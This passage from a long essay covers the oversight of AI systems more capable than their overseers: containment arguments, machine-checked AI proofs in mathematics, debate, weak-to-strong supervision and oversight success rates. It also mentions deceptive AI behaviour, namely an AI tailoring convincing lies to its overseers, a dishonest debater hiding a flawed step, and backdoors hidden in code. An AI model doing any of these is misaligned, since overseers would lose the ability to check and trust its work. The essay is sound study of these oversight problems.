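Yampolskiy quotes a historical argument of this kind. People in the tenth century could not have contained people from the twentieth, although both had the same brains, and there is no reason to think that we are the first generation to know all the true laws of the universe. The argument is good, but it shows that a lead in knowledge is enough to make an agent strongly uncontainable, even without a difference in quality. Tenth-century guards could have learned in an afternoon what a radio does, but such a lesson would not help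 them if the prisoner's advantage were in the quality of its thinking.

Yampolskiy also offers a proof that nobody can predict a superintelligence, but it shows at most that nobody can predict all of its decisions. A person who could predict them all could make the same decisions herself, so she would be as intelligent as it is, which contradicts the definition. She could still predict some of them, as a novice can often tell that a grandmaster is about to recapture a queen. The makers of Deep Blue could not foresee its moves, but they rightly expected it to try to win. People may know what a system will achieve without knowing how, which is reassuring only if they are confident about its goals.

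How much an agent can surprise us depends on how well we understand the domain it works in. Noughts and crosses has so few positions that no intelligence could find a move we have not considered. Well-established science also rules out some surprises, such as turning lead into gold chemically. Human psychology is much less well understood, and people have repeatedly discovered unexpected ways to influence one another.

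Strong uncontainability is worse for overseers than great speed. Slowing a fast system down gives a reviewer time to follow its plan, but a reviewer who does not recognise what a plan will do can study it for a year, find nothing wrong and approve it. She could instead allow the system only actions whose effects she understands, which might be safe but would give up much of the system's value.

### Serving the ants

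Conitzer explores this downside in a series of short memoirs by imagined humans who faithfully serve ants. He assumes that the ants have somehow made humans do what ants want, as the ants themselves conceive of it. He sets aside whether anyone could achieve this, because the memoirs are about what success would look like.

In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants' colonies and kill anteaters with spears. They never study the world, because no ant could have asked them to, and when a disease kills the ants, the humans do not know what to do. In later versions the humans are allowed to do science, but the ants' concepts still restrict how they can help. Humans who are only allowed to give information tell the ants where food and predators are, but cannot explain infection. Humans who are only allowed to do things that ants would recognise lead the sick ants away from the colony,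 but they are not allowed to make an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse.

Giving the humans more freedom creates other problems. In one memoir, they get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on vast farms and release them beside the colonies. Sometimes an anteater eats many ants before the humans kill it. No ant could understand what an anteater farm is, even after the fact. In another memoir, the humans must never alter the anthill but may do anything else to protect it. They fill Mars with laboratories and then expand through the galaxy, while the ants remain on Earth, unaware that other planets exist.

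The last memoir describes a council that tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. After some controversy, it decides to send ants through space at close to the speed of light, so that they can watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, since an ant that could understand the choice would no longer be much like an ant. If the council gave up and maximised the ants' pleasure instead, it would be following its own idea of what is good for them.

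People have one advantage over the ants, in that our general concepts, such as health, cover remedies nobody has yet imagined. A patient can ask a doctor to cure her without knowing any pharmacology, and can judge the treatment partly by how she feels afterwards. A request like that would have dealt with the fungus. It works less well when she cannot detect the harm or connect it with its cause, as with the anteater farms, and it gives no guidance on options that would change what she wants.

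Conitzer thinks that much depends on whether there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion. If there are, a superintelligence might discover them and need fewer instructions from us, although we might not like what it found. He also considers the possibility that AI will not go much further than we have, so that people could follow its reasoning with a lot of effort and help. He sees no good grounds for confidence in this, because it requires that nothing important lies beyond what we can learn. Deutsch believes that nothing important does. If he is right, someone could teach us about a threat like the fungus, which the ants could never understand, but perhaps not before it reached us.

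## Understanding and checking what people could not have found

A club chess player who faces a modern engine can be sure she will lose, but she cannot predict which moves will beat her. If the engine gives up its queen and reports a forced mate in twelve, she may be able to confirm the mate without knowing why it works. People who oversee a more capable system may likewise have some of these four abilities but not others: predicting its choices, predicting whether it will succeed, checking its result, and understanding the result well enough to use the idea themselves.

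Predicting success is often the easiest, and chess ratings even put a number on it. In the Elo rating system, a player whose rating is d points higher than her opponent's can expect to score

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.91. With a lead of 2,000 points, the weaker player can expect about one point in 100,000 games. The prediction requires only the results of earlier games, and nobody has to foresee a single move.

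Checking the mate takes more work. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, uses a queen sacrifice like this one as an example of an ideal explanation, because showing the forced mate proves the decision was right. But the proof has to cover every defence. If the opponent has only three legal replies at each of eleven turns, there are 177,147 lines of play, so the club player would let a computer check them. She would then know that the sacrifice works, but she might not recognise a similar chance in her next game. If she still could not follow the reason after a good teacher had explained it, she and the engine would have a comprehension gap between them.

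### What a weaker mind can predict

Yampolskiy's argument that nobody can predict all the decisions of a smarter system relies on the idea that whoever could predict them could also make them. But the club player can run a second copy of the engine with the same settings and know each move in advance, although she plays no better than before. So the argument applies to people working alone. Overseers of software can often do better by first running a copy of the system on the task in a sealed test environment. This is reliable only if the test is similar enough to the real situation that the copy behaves as the original would.

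For some programs, there may be no quicker way to find out what they will do than to run them. Yampolskiy cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can determine for every program whether it will ever produce a particular output. The theorem doesn't rule out proving such things about a particular program, and engineers do so for some safety-critical software. He also cites work on cellular automata, the family that includes Rule 110. In some of them, the large-scale pattern is predictable even though there is no shortcut to working out the state of a single cell.

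Bostrom hoped for large-scale predictions of this kind about superintelligence. He argued that its builders can influence its values and that those values will determine what the world becomes. He concluded that we could list the plausible values and expect the world to settle into a state that fits one of them. This resembles the chess prediction, but the rules of chess define winning, whereas Bostrom's prediction depends on the builders knowing which values the system ended up with. Yampolskiy describes the resulting problem as Vinge's Principle: whoever designs a smarter agent has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the agent will do.

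### A counterexample anyone can check

Mathematics is a good place to separate checking from understanding, because a proof is either correct or not, and AI systems produced several major results in 2026. One of these results disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns maps that take a list of numbers and return a list of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant describes how such a map stretches space around each point. If it is the same everywhere and not zero, two different inputs that are close enough together always give different outputs. The conjecture held that in this case two different inputs give different outputs however far apart they are, so the map can be reversed.

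In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a map for which this is false, and credited Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work that led to it. The map turns x, y and z into three new numbers:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the inputs (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both give (−1/4, 0, 0), which anyone can confirm by hand in a few minutes. Calculating the determinant takes longer but is also routine. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), an entry dated the day of the announcement, checks the map with the proof-checking software Isabelle. Others checked it the same day in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works on Lean, told Fortune (2026)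 that this had happened before he woke up.

It is much less obvious how anyone could have found the map. The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), points out that the determinant could have had terms up to degree 18, so about 1,300 coefficients had to be zero. Three general polynomials of degree seven in three variables have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each, so a blind search would have been very unlikely to succeed.

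Within about a day of the announcement, Tao wrote an explanation based on ordinary algebra. A linear polynomial times a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three different linear factors, and any of them can be the linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same product. But a small change to a pair cannot swap one factor for another, so once the scale is fixed, pairs that are close together have different products. The conjecture ruled out this combination. The pairs still have to be cut down to a set that matches three-dimensional space, and one way of doing this works. Tao verifies this by calculation but has no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation".

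*Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, shows by another route that some simple properties explain which terms appear in the map, but not their coefficients. Tao's route does produce the coefficients, through the step he finds miraculous. So people could check the counterexample completely on the first day and understand most of it on the second. People had not thought of the idea, but nothing in it seems beyond human minds, and a good student could learn it and apply it elsewhere.

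### A proof that arrived unreadable

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis was harder to understand. The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, in which the task is to determine whether n switches can be set to satisfy every rule on a list. Each rule names a position for each of three switches, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that every algorithm needs exponential time in the hardest cases, at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero.

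On 26 October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm found by its AI. As the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), its running time is, apart from a much smaller factor,

2^O(n log log n / √(log n)).

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. The practical gain is tiny. If we ignore the constant hidden in the O and use base-2 logarithms, the exponent is still 97 per cent of n for a million switches, and it falls to half of n only at about 10⁷⁷ switches. The effect on theory is large, because researchers had used the hypothesis to show that many other problems are hard. Those conclusions may still be true, but the hypothesis no longer supports them.

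OpenAI had a Lean proof, so a computer had already checked the result when the public first saw it, but people still had to understand it. According to *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), OpenAI asked the computer scientist Ryan Williams to organise the work of understanding and publishing the result, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, without pay or confidentiality agreements. Impagliazzo said that the first version they received was completely unreadable, and the group produced a clearer one before the release. The group also plans a proof that people can read in full, an online review before the end of the year and a meeting in 2027.

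Other researchers moved faster, and within two days Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof, giving up the best possible running time to make the argument easier to follow. By then Bernardo Subercaseaux had also noticed that the result gives a faster way to simulate a class of theoretical machines. Drawing a new consequence is better evidence of understanding a proof than agreeing with each line. A month later, as Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page elementary proof. They say that the main ideas behind its constructions are their own, but that they used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and try out approaches.

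Even so, a simpler proof may not explain why a result is true. In Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026), Clément Canonne compared the many results that relied on the hypothesis to a collapsed web and said, "We have no idea why yet." He said this in the first days, before most of the simpler proofs could have had much effect.

### What Lean settles

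OpenAI announced its proof of the local smoothing conjecture on the same day. The conjecture, which dates from 1991, is roughly that waves cannot stay intensely focused for long. The AI found the proof on 18 October, and a Lean version existed a day later. Expert referees might have needed a year or more to check such a long argument in a difficult field. Mathematicians could also use the result at once, without understanding the proof, because they already knew that it would imply the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how thin a shape can be if it contains a line segment in every direction.

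OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts the company released the same day as "a form of raw research data", which outside experts would have to turn into understanding. This is a fair description of a machine-checked proof, which gives people certainty that a statement is true but leaves them to work out why.

This certainty is valuable for oversight because it does not depend on trusting the author. Buzzard warns that language models tend to bridge gaps in a proof with plausible filler, which Lean rejects. But someone still has to read the statement being proved. Stefan Szeider, who reviewed OpenAI's material on the Exponential Time Hypothesis and expected it to hold up, said that researchers needed to confirm that the formal statement means what it is claimed to mean. If a definition of "running time" were subtly wrong, for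 example, the software would correctly certify a different theorem. Fortunately, the statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof.

Some fields are also awkward to put into Lean. *Complexity and Lean* (2026), another of Fortnow's posts, gives the example that a computer can combine a few simple operations in a reasonable time. This step was so obvious that he did not mention it when he wrote out the proof, but it is very complicated to formalise. OpenAI's large batch of results on 6 October included a theorem that randomness does not help computers with very little memory. The theorem had no Lean proof at the time, but the company posted one within about ten days.

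### Solving problems and understanding them

People could check proofs without understanding them long before AI. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a student on a manuscript by Johan Håstad, until he felt he had checked every step. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind the proof, he "had nothing". He really understood the result only years later, after he and a colleague wrote a different proof. He gave up on fully understanding some other famous theorems and trusts that somebody has read them properly.

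AI makes this gap wider by producing results faster than people can absorb them. The October batch contained 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems, according to Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*. Someone who studied one manuscript a week would need almost fourteen years. (The AI had solved fewer than a tenth of the problems it was given.)

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, had objected to this way of working a month earlier. Their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), accepts that AI can solve major problems but calls solving them "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, whoever solved a famous problem almost certainly had a new insight, which others then discussed, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. If an AI solves the problem without such an insight, the solution is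 no longer a sign that understanding has advanced. The medallists also fear that AI companies announce results too hastily to credit earlier work, and that fewer mathematicians will learn to ask good questions.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that the standard of understanding has always changed. The classification of finite simple groups is already too long for any one mathematician to absorb fully, and he expects groups of people to interpret AI proofs in the same way. In October, experts simplified the refutation within days, which partly supports his view. But the refutation was one of the most surprising results in the field for decades, and several leading researchers dropped other work for it. Few of the 722 manuscripts will get as much attention.

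People seem able to follow the new AI proofs so far. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that experts called the AI's solution to a geometry problem about unit distances "clever" and "elegant". Henry Yuen, who proved a weaker version of another theorem in 2016, writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he presumes the AI's proof of that theorem is correct but needs time to digest it. The proof starts where his paper left off and adds techniques that specialists in neighbouring fields probably know between them. The AI's wider knowledge could therefore explain the result, even if it thinks no better than those specialists do.

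### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

To learn from a superhuman system that cannot explain itself, people have to extract its ideas. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried this with the chess program AlphaZero in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*. They looked for patterns in the program's internal numbers that distinguished the plans it chose from the ones it rejected. They discarded patterns that also fitted human games well, and kept those they could teach to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero by showing it examples.

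Four leading grandmasters then chose moves in a set of positions, saw AlphaZero's moves for those positions, and chose moves in new positions based on the same concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often in the new positions than in the first set, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

Each set contained only 12 to 16 positions, so the smallest gain was one extra move and the largest about five. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's choices. The study is good evidence that strong players can pick up some superhuman ideas from examples alone. It doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's ideas they could learn, because the researchers deliberately selected concepts that could be taught to a weaker player.

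Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) make learning part of what they require of a superhuman system. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, they imagine an observer who watches a system produce one thing after another and tries to predict what comes next. Let L(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items. The output is novel if, however much the observer has seen, later items eventually become harder to predict:

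for every T > t there is a later T′ with L(t, T′) > L(t, T).

It is learnable if seeing more of the output always helps:

L(t′, T) < L(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T.

A system is open-ended for an observer if its output is both new to them and something they can learn from. Random noise doesn't qualify, because studying it never helps anyone predict it. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft. The designs might be new to a mouse but impossible for it to learn from, while an engineering student could find them both new and instructive.

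The definition shows why a comprehension gap depends on who is looking, but it is too strict as a requirement for superintelligence. If a machine produced working cures that no human could ever learn to design, most people would still call it superintelligent. Overseers would do better to treat learnability as something to test and, where possible, to demand. Testing it also gives them some protection against false explanations. Yampolskiy warns that an advanced AI could tailor a convincing lie to the listener's abilities. A person who has only heard a false explanation may feel that she understands it, but she is less likely to solve new problems with it.

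### Work without a proof checker

Doctors can check whether a treatment works without a proof or an understanding of how it works. They used aspirin for more than seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. If an AI proposed a drug against the resistant bacterium and nobody could follow its reasons, a trial could still show whether patients recovered. But a trial can detect only the effects it measures, and only if they appear before it ends. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular harm, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, and a shorter trial would miss a harm that takes ten years to appear. If doctors understood how the drug works, they would know which rare or late effects to look for.

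Policy and strategy are even harder to check. If an AI recommends a reform of a country's pension system, economists can check the arithmetic, compare the forecasts with past data and try parts of the plan in one region, but they cannot observe the next forty years both with and without the reform. A plan for avoiding a war may be tried only once, and if there is no war, nobody will know for certain whether the plan prevented it. Szeider's concern about the formal statement is also much more serious for policy, because policy goals are harder to state exactly than theorems. A government that asks for "less crime" may get a policy that makes people report fewer crimes.

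Overseers then have to rely on the system's record of success. That record helps predict how the system will do on similar tasks, as long as it is still pursuing the same goal. It is weakest for unusual, high-stakes decisions, where people would most want advice from a more intelligent system. Lean's success in mathematics is therefore a poor guide to strategy, although overseers can still break a plan into claims and verify the ones that can be tested.

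### Debate and weaker supervisors

When no direct test exists, an overseer might use one AI to expose the errors of another. In debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them. Proponents hope that pointing out a flaw is easier than finding the answer. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges picked the right answer 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without one. For AI judges, the figures were 76 and 48 per cent.

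These judges could have understood the stories if they had been allowed to read them, so they lacked information rather than ability. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) included tasks in mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge's only disadvantage was being a weaker model. Debate still worked better than listening to a single AI that might be arguing for the wrong answer. But compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only when the judge was missing a text, and results were mixed otherwise. Long arguments are also a problem for debate. If a dishonest debater hides one error in a thousand-step argument, the honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to find the faulty step.

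Another approach is to let a weak model train a stronger one. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained strong models on labels that weaker models had produced, mistakes included. They measured how much of the gap between the two the strong model recovered:

recovered share = (strong model's score − weak supervisor's score) / (score with correct labels − weak supervisor's score).

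If a supervisor scores 60 on a task and a strong model trained on correct labels scores 90, the gap between them is 30 points. A strong model that scores 75 when trained on the supervisor's labels has recovered half of that gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half the gap when supervised by a model at the level of GPT-2, and nearly 80 per cent when the training also encouraged it to keep its own answers when it was confident in them. When the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, strong models rarely recovered more than 20 per cent. A strong model can do much better than its supervisor, but the improvement depends heavily on the task. The experiments measure only whether the model learns what the supervisor was trying to teach, and none of these models was trying to deceive its supervisor.

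*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) treats oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger system that tries to get past it, and gives each player an Elo rating in that game. As a model's general ability rises, its rating in the game stays flat while it is too weak to play properly, then climbs roughly in a straight line, and levels off once it has mastered the game. The slopes can differ between attack and defence, so a 400-point lead in general ability may give a much larger advantage in one game than in another.

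The paper then considers a chain in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Smaller steps make each check easier, but more checks have to succeed. If each of five steps works 90 per cent of the time, all five work only 59 per cent of the time. Engels and colleagues estimate that, with the best number of steps and a total gap of 400 points, oversight would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time in debate, 13.5 per cent in Mafia (a party game in which players try to identify hidden enemies), 10 per cent in finding a backdoor hidden in code, and 9.4 per cent in a war game. The rates fall further as the gap widens.

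The estimates come from simple games between language models, so the percentages are not forecasts for real systems. Developers could also improve the odds, for instance by requiring an AI to write code in a plain style that makes a backdoor harder to hide, or by requiring a machine-checked proof that the code does what it should. But even the best of the four results is close to 50%, at a gap in ability far smaller than the one between a club player and a chess engine.

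## Collective knowledge: what a system can draw on

An AI that reasons no better than its overseers can still be hard for them to check because it has read more. Its collective knowledge comes from two sources. One is humanity's recorded knowledge, which a language model takes in during training and can look up later with a search tool. The other is the experience of its own copies, such as the thousands of conversations and programming jobs that one company's model handles at once.

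To benefit fully from a fact, a system must store it, recall it when it is relevant, and combine it with other facts. Suppose a system's training data includes a 1974 veterinary journal reporting that a compound dissolves bacterial coatings in cattle. The system has stored the fact if it can answer a direct question about the compound. It can recall the fact when relevant if it mentions the compound in response to a question about resistant bacteria that doesn't refer to coatings or cattle. It can combine the fact with others if it connects the compound with a recent paper on human lungs and proposes a treatment that appears in neither source.

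AI is most plainly superhuman in how much it can store. Genewein and colleagues note that current systems can already memorise large parts of the internet, and they think the technological limit is probably still far off. Combining facts takes more than knowledge, because noticing which two facts belong together depends partly on quality.

### A system that has read everything and learns nothing

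*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that Good's and Bostrom's definitions confuse competence with the ability to learn. We call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, although she cannot do much yet, and an expert intelligent because of what he can already do. We would still call the expert intelligent if a drug stopped him from forming long-term memories but he went on solving hard problems. In people the two abilities nearly always go together, but AI developers routinely separate them by training a system and then releasing a fixed version that works without learning.

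A system that had read everything written up to the end of 2025, and could recall and combine all of it, might at first far outperform people at nearly every intellectual task, which is all that most definitions of superintelligence require. If the system never changed after that and a new disease appeared, it could reason about the first case reports when a doctor included them in its input, but it would keep nothing after the session ended. Five years later, the records might be too long to supply all at once, while a junior doctor who had treated the disease throughout would know it well. By these competence-based definitions, the system would gradually stop being a superintelligence even though it had not changed.

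Scoring a system over its whole lifetime would avoid this odd result. Genewein and colleagues suggest a lifetime score for comparing AI with their theoretical ideal, and say the comparison should use the learning algorithm instead of one trained model. Drexler would instead have a developer collect experience from many running copies, train a new version on it, test that version and release it. The developer and the model, taken together, would then learn, although no released version would. This works well if the subject changes slowly, but in an epidemic a six-month wait for the next version could be disastrous.

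Drexler's main reason for the distinction is control. If every intelligent system had to keep learning, it would also keep changing, and overseers could never be sure that earlier safety tests still applied. A fixed version removes much of this worry, but a search tool or a file of notes can still bring in material that the tests did not cover.

### Learning by averaging

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, explains why copies of a digital model could learn so much more than people. He points out that what a brain has learned depends on its particular hardware and is lost when the brain dies. A teacher cannot copy her connections into a pupil's head, so the pupil has to learn to give the same answers as she does, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process".

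Identical digital models can share what they learn directly. Each copy studies different data and works out how it would change its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. All the copies then adopt the average change:

new weight = old weight + (change 1 + change 2 + … + change N) / N.

If a weight is 0.50 and three copies compute changes of +0.04, −0.02 and +0.01, the average change is +0.01, so the weight becomes 0.51 in all three. Each copy has now learned something from all three sets of data, although it processed only one.

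In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, an interview transcript, Hinton says that copies of a model with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits when they pool their learning by averaging their changes. A person listening to a clear presentation takes in about 13 bits a second and would need about 2,400 years to receive that much. This comparison overstates the machines' advantage, because most of those bits are tiny adjustments, while a sentence like "Boil the water first" carries only about 20 bits and can save a life. Averaging also dilutes rare lessons. If one copy in a thousand proposes a change and the rest propose none, the change shrinks to a thousandth of its size. The method also requires matching networks, so two companies with different models could not pool their learning this way.

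Genewein and colleagues note that besides copying a system's memory, developers can share its experience by storing recordings of its work and replaying them to train another system. They suggest that developers could replay many lifetimes of experience to train a specialist, then run as many copies as they need. But learning from recordings is sometimes a poor substitute for doing the work. If a recording shows a doctor prescribing a drug but leaves out the faint rash that made her choose it, a system trained on it may give the drug to the wrong patients.

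Today's deployed systems use only some of these advantages. Companies copy their models onto thousands of machines, and the models can hold several books in working memory. Developers average weight changes across many processors during training, but the copies that serve the public do not usually exchange weight changes as they work. What one copy works out generally reaches the others only if someone puts it in a shared file or the company trains a later model on it.

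More sharing might even lead to shallower understanding. Genewein and colleagues describe an argument by Neil Lawrence that people form deep, general models of the world because they can communicate so little. Similarly, a student who can take the whole textbook into the exam may never work out what its chapters have in common. Models trained on human writing seem to pick up many human abstractions, but Genewein and colleagues say it is unclear whether that is enough.

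### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

Combining published facts does not take a superhuman mind. In 1986 Don Swanson, a mathematician and information scientist, proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease, in which cold cuts off the blood flow to the fingers. One group of papers linked the disease to thick blood, clumping platelets and narrowed blood vessels. Another group showed that fish oil counteracts all three. The two groups did not cite each other, but Swanson noticed the connection.

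*Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* describes an early version of his method:

1. Choose a problem C, such as Raynaud's disease, and search the titles of medical papers about it.
2. Search the titles of papers about a possible remedy A, such as fish oil.
3. List the terms B that appear in both sets, such as "blood viscosity".

If A affects B and B affects C, but no paper connects A with C, researchers can test the hypothesis that A affects C. Swanson called such connections "undiscovered public knowledge" and found one between magnesium and migraine.

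They remain hypotheses, since A may affect B too weakly to matter, or only in some patients. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports a trial in which 32 patients took either fish oil or olive oil and researchers timed how long they could tolerate cold. After six weeks, the median time before an attack in the fish-oil group had risen from 31 to 47 minutes. Among patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease, the researchers could no longer provoke an attack in 5 of 11 who took fish oil, compared with 1 of 9 who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's was caused by another disease did not benefit. The trial supports Swanson's idea for patients without another disease causing their Raynaud's, though in groups this small one or two people make a large difference.

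The hard part of Swanson's method is choosing what to combine. Ten thousand medical topics form nearly 50 million pairs, and common words such as "blood" connect many of them. A language model could help by judging whether a connection makes biological sense. *BioVerge* (2025) gives AI agents this task and has them propose, evaluate and revise hypotheses.

It is hard to tell how good the resulting hypotheses are. *Continuous Knowledge Metabolism* (2026) points out that researchers have judged earlier systems by present-day standards, such as reviewers' opinions, laboratory tests or the system's own assessment. It proposes checking instead whether later papers pursue the predicted direction. This is harder to game, but scientists can pursue a fashionable idea that is wrong. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (2025) tested that year's models on whole research projects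 and found gaps in what they could do.

### Discoveries that somebody had already made

The best record of AI's use of the literature comes from mathematics. Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists more than 1,100 problems posed by Paul Erdős, and GPT-5 found solutions to ten of them in published papers. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, an OpenAI vice-president announced in October 2025 that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems, then deleted the post after Bloom objected. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) describes the work correctly and explains that it was useful because mathematicians had been wasting effort on problems that others had already solved.

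Two months later, Google DeepMind ran its research agent Aletheia on the 700 problems then marked open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team could grade 200 of Aletheia's candidate solutions. Of these, 137 were fundamentally flawed and another 50 were correct only under a misreading of the problem. The remaining 13 were five apparently new solutions, five that Aletheia had located in the literature, and three that it had worked out but that people later found already in print. The answer to one of those three, problem 1089, was in a passing remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seemed unaware that they had solved an Erdős problem. Another was nearly the same as a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test.

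Feng and colleagues found that searching the literature took longer than checking the proofs. Their count of new solutions fell from nine to five as they searched and consulted outside experts. They warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training data without identifying the source. A proof checker such as Lean cannot detect this because it tests whether a proof is correct, not whether it is new. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that 13 out of 700 is not a success rate for proofs, because it counts both problems that were solved and existing solutions that were found.

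Some AI solutions seem to be new. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that a forum member skilled at finding forgotten papers looked for an earlier solution and found none. One of Feng's co-authors, who had worked on the problem, says the AI's argument closely follows earlier human ones. The solution is therefore a good example of combining known methods, which is more than retrieval but less than a new idea.

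Wide reading helps less with harder problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AIs on 68 problems still open in August 2026, which Bloom had chosen for their interest and difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3 per cent) with a budget of $300 per problem. The major proofs of autumn 2026 show that AI can do much better, but the low score suggests that many of the Erdős problems AI solved early on were easy ones that few people had tried.

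Other fields have had similar false alarms. In November 2026 a Google researcher announced that his AI agents had discovered a Maya site in Mexico in laser survey data. *AI-Pilled Tech Bro Claims His Agents Found an Ancient Maya Site* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the site was not in the Mexican government's database, but that archaeologists already knew about it. The researcher conceded this. His agents had correctly spotted the ruins, and failed only to find out that the site was already known.

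People also make the opposite mistake and overlook a new result. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model, while writing a paper on matrix multiplication, proved a result about circuit size that researchers had sought since the 1970s. Nobody at the company noticed until two outside mathematicians pointed it out. The model had added to the undiscovered public knowledge that Swanson was looking for.

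### When the source may be a private conversation

A published source can at least be found by a specialist.

  

OpenAI announced results from its model Astra in August 2026. Within days, the mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio noticed that the announcement left out papers that one result relied on, and the company amended it. In *Criptomnesia*, Bucci (2026) contrasts this with cases where the possible source is a private conversation with a chatbot, which outsiders cannot inspect.

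One such case concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. On 8 September OpenAI announced that its AI had proved that these equations can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Twelve hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had published a related result. They had reached it mostly with OpenAI's programming tool Codex, where they kept all their drafts. OpenAI had started its own work after hearing a rumour that it only later traced to them.

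Smithsonian Magazine quotes OpenAI as saying its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's work, but that it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from their use had helped improve its models. The company later gave the New York Times a more strongly worded statement. Buckmaster says he does not know whether OpenAI used the data and is not accusing anyone. OpenAI says the proofs differ significantly.

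Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits Claude with the discovery, made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that a University of Copenhagen expert said his team had been sharing its research with Claude, and that the finding matched their work.

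None of this proves that an idea passed from a user to a later model. If it did, one copy's experience reached another, which is how collective knowledge is supposed to grow, but the record of who had the idea was lost. Bucci notes that a company can check whether a conversation was in its training data. Tracing how that conversation influenced a particular answer is much harder.

### Reviewing answers that cross fields

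No single reviewer knows every field that an AI's answer may draw on. If a system proposes a treatment for the resistant bacterium, a microbiologist can check that the compound dissolves the coating and a toxicologist can check the dose, but perhaps neither will ask whether fragments of the dissolved coating will inflame the patient's lungs. A panel of experts covers more fields, but its members must also check how their fields interact. Ten fields form 45 pairs, and some problems involve three or more fields at once.

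Choosing the panel is also difficult, because people may not know in advance which fields matter. Reviewing OpenAI's matrix paper required knowledge of circuits, and people with that knowledge saw the paper because it was public. Publication works well for mathematics, but it is the wrong way to review an answer that might help someone build a weapon.

Harmless pieces of information can become dangerous when combined. A museum's floor plan, its guards' rota and the manual for its alarm are each harmless, but together they make up most of a plan for a burglary. A reviewer who checks documents one at a time could approve each one and miss the danger. Swanson's list of overlooked connections included one about viruses as weapons.

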